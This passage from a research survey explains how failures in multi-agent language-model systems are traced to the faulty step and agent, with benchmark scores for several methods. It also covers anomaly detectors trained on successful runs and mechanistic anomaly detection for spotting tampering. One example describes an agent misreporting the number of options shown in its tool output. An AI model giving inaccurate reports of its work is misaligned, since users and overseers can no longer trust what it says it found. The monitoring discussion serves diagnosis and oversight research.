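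Their diagnostic program combines a model of normal behaviour with this list of faults. It generates constraints from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far, and checks each step against them. For example, when an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, the program counted the options in the tool's output and found a different number. A language model then reads the list of violations and chooses the decisive step and the fault category. Barke and colleagues report that this locates the decisive step 75% more accurately, on average, than earlier work.

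Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, add something like Sherlock's prior probabilities. They found that a team's failures vary with how it is organised. For instance, a chain of agents tends to lose information along the way, while a team with a central coordinator tends to have verification problems. They told a language model how the team was organised and how often each MAST failure occurs in teams of that kind. This raised a small model's F1 score, averaged over the 14 modes, from 0.173 to 0.350, but a stronger model's only from 0.372 to 0.399.

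Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, criticise methods that rely on lists of known errors because they miss breakdowns in reasoning and coordination that fit none of the categories. In their method, one language model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, three others review the proposal, and the first model is then trained on those reviews.

### How often the methods find the right step

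The usual test is Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the failures from automatically generated teams, Xia and colleagues reached 69% for the agent and 38% for the step. Their test was small, since every score they report on it is a multiple of 1/42. On another dataset, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports finding the right step in 28% to 31% of cases and the right type of failure in 42% to 46%. A language model that simply reads the whole log found the right step in 2% to 4%.

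Many of the mistakes occur because an error's consequences can look worse than the error itself. For example, if an agent clicks on the wrong link and lands on an irrelevant page, the click looks ordinary in the log, while the failed attempts to recover look much worse. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested language models on logs with a deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1 identified the right step 58.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 57.2%. When they were wrong, they usually chose a later step, with a median delay of eight steps. Xia and colleagues found that their methods often attributed failures to the agents assigned to check the work, because earlier mistakes become visible there. Neurons that merely respond to an atypical neuron can look faulty for the same reason.

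Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, correct for this with a method called SOAP, which treats a step as more suspicious if the later steps that relied on it look wrong. SOAP uses a language model's attention to estimate how much each step relied on earlier ones. They compared SOAP with methods that learn from other kinds of data, using the same 9-billion-parameter model throughout.

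| Method | What it learns from | Right step, average of five test sets | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | Successful runs only | 24% | 10–57% |
| SOAP | Failed runs, without marking the faulty step | 41% | 23–62% |
| StepFinder | Runs with artificial errors, with the faulty step marked | 17% | 7–30% |
| ErrorProbe | Nothing further; the model reads the log and checks its own analysis | 32% | 20–55% |

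Of these methods, only OAT learns purely from normal behaviour, and SOAP scored higher than OAT on every test set. The comparison slightly favours SOAP, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using some labelled failures. StepFinder had the most detailed information about errors but the lowest average, perhaps because planted errors differ from those that agents actually make. The methods also differ in other ways, so the training data may not fully explain the results.

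All these scores are based on the assumption that there is one right step to find. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the agents recovered from the error labelled decisive in Who&When and failed later because of a different one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures of a customer-service agent by replaying them. An action put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the rest, the agent stopped too early, and the step where it gave up was marked by convention. On their data, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without any use of the log. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step. Several published methods still beat such simple rules on other datasets, but a high score means little without that comparison.

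### From different to harmful

Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that learns only from successful runs. It measures how far the agent's activations at each step are from their average in those runs, and scores each run by its most unusual step. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps and 0.43 for asking a language model whether the run had succeeded. It fell to 0.62 on failures that produced no error message from any tool. Using labelled failures to adjust how the detector combined its activation score with two other signals raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862.

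This detector can't distinguish an agent that has given up from one that has found an unfamiliar way to help the customer, because both may have activations far from the average. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first, because most alarms would be false where failures are rare.

A machine's system model usually comes from its design, so a multiplier that outputs 4 instead of 6 is faulty by definition. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) relies instead on trusted data, which show only what has been usual. An alarm therefore means that the network produced the output differently than it did on those data, and the output may be harmless.

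A repairer who learns that an inverter is in Sherlock's unknown mode can replace it without finding out how it failed. But someone who receives an alarm about the diamond can't just replace a part and must decide whether to trust the picture. Either a fake diamond or a new but honest defence could have set off the alarm, and telling them apart requires either a description of what tampering looks like or a person to open the vault.
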